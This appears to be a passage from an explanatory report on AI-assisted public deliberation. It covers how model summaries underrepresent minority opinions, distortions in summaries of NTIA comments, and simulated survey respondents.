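People may also rank a statement highly because it is too vague to offend anyone. Flechtner argues that the rankings cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or just accepted convenient wording, and suggests measuring their reasoning with the DRI. Palomo Hernández objects that the system overvalues agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private. These are good reasons not to treat the system as a full replacement for discussion, but participants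 can still correct its predictions.

A similar system shows why that power is needed. Lazar and Manuali report that, in *Generative Social Choice*, 84 per cent of participants said a generated statement captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. The other 16 per cent did not, which the researchers learned only by asking them.

### Minority opinions in summaries

Rare views can be lost even when the participants are real, because somebody still has to summarise what they said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, an October 2025 study, collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI had changed their lives. The models' summaries represented minority opinions less well than others.

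The researchers defined minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted those who said yes. Second, they used software to find opinions with unusual content. On tariffs, it compared people who took the same side and selected the 10 per cent whose statements were furthest in content from the ones most like them. On AI, it looked for unusual statements within groups of opinions on similar themes.

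| Definition of minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own judgement | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual content, average gap | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gaps measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much worse the summaries represented minority opinions. They are modest but not negligible, since the best and worst models typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.1 on the main quality measures. When the researchers split opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so the difference in group size does not explain the result.

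The two definitions picked out largely different people. One participant who felt in the minority wrote that it was too early to judge the tariffs, which is not a rare view. The software selected someone who said that tariffs helped restart conversations about race, and another who used AI to brew kombucha. The software's definition comes closer to identifying niche views, but it also includes ordinary opinions that come with an unusual example.

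A trained model scored how well each summary represented each opinion. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). It may also have given unusual opinions low scores because it failed to recognise them in a summary. The study shows a consistent tendency, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Lazar and Manuali cite a related problem with summaries of public comments on AI policy, which the NTIA, an American government agency, had requested. When researchers used language models to summarise the comments, the models often changed their meaning in subtle but significant ways. Organisers can limit the damage by showing contributors the draft and asking whether it includes their point. The accountant, for example, would be the person most likely to notice if a summary left out their objection.

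### Documented uses

The applied projects that Lazar and Manuali describe consulted real people. Meta used deliberative polls to develop rules on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Recursive Public, which built on a Taiwanese scheme for public input into politics, let participants propose statements about AI and vote on one another's. A language model summarised the arguments and grouped similar ones. The participants' priorities then determined the topic of a further discussion, which produced policy guidelines.

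Another group of researchers has moved closer to simulating the public by training language models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences. They aimed to let such models represent people in collective decisions. This was an experiment and did not replace any votes.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports that simulated survey respondents are entering academic and commercial use. The paper compared how the beliefs of people and persona agents changed after both received the same balanced information. All five leading models failed the test, mainly on topics tied to people's identities.
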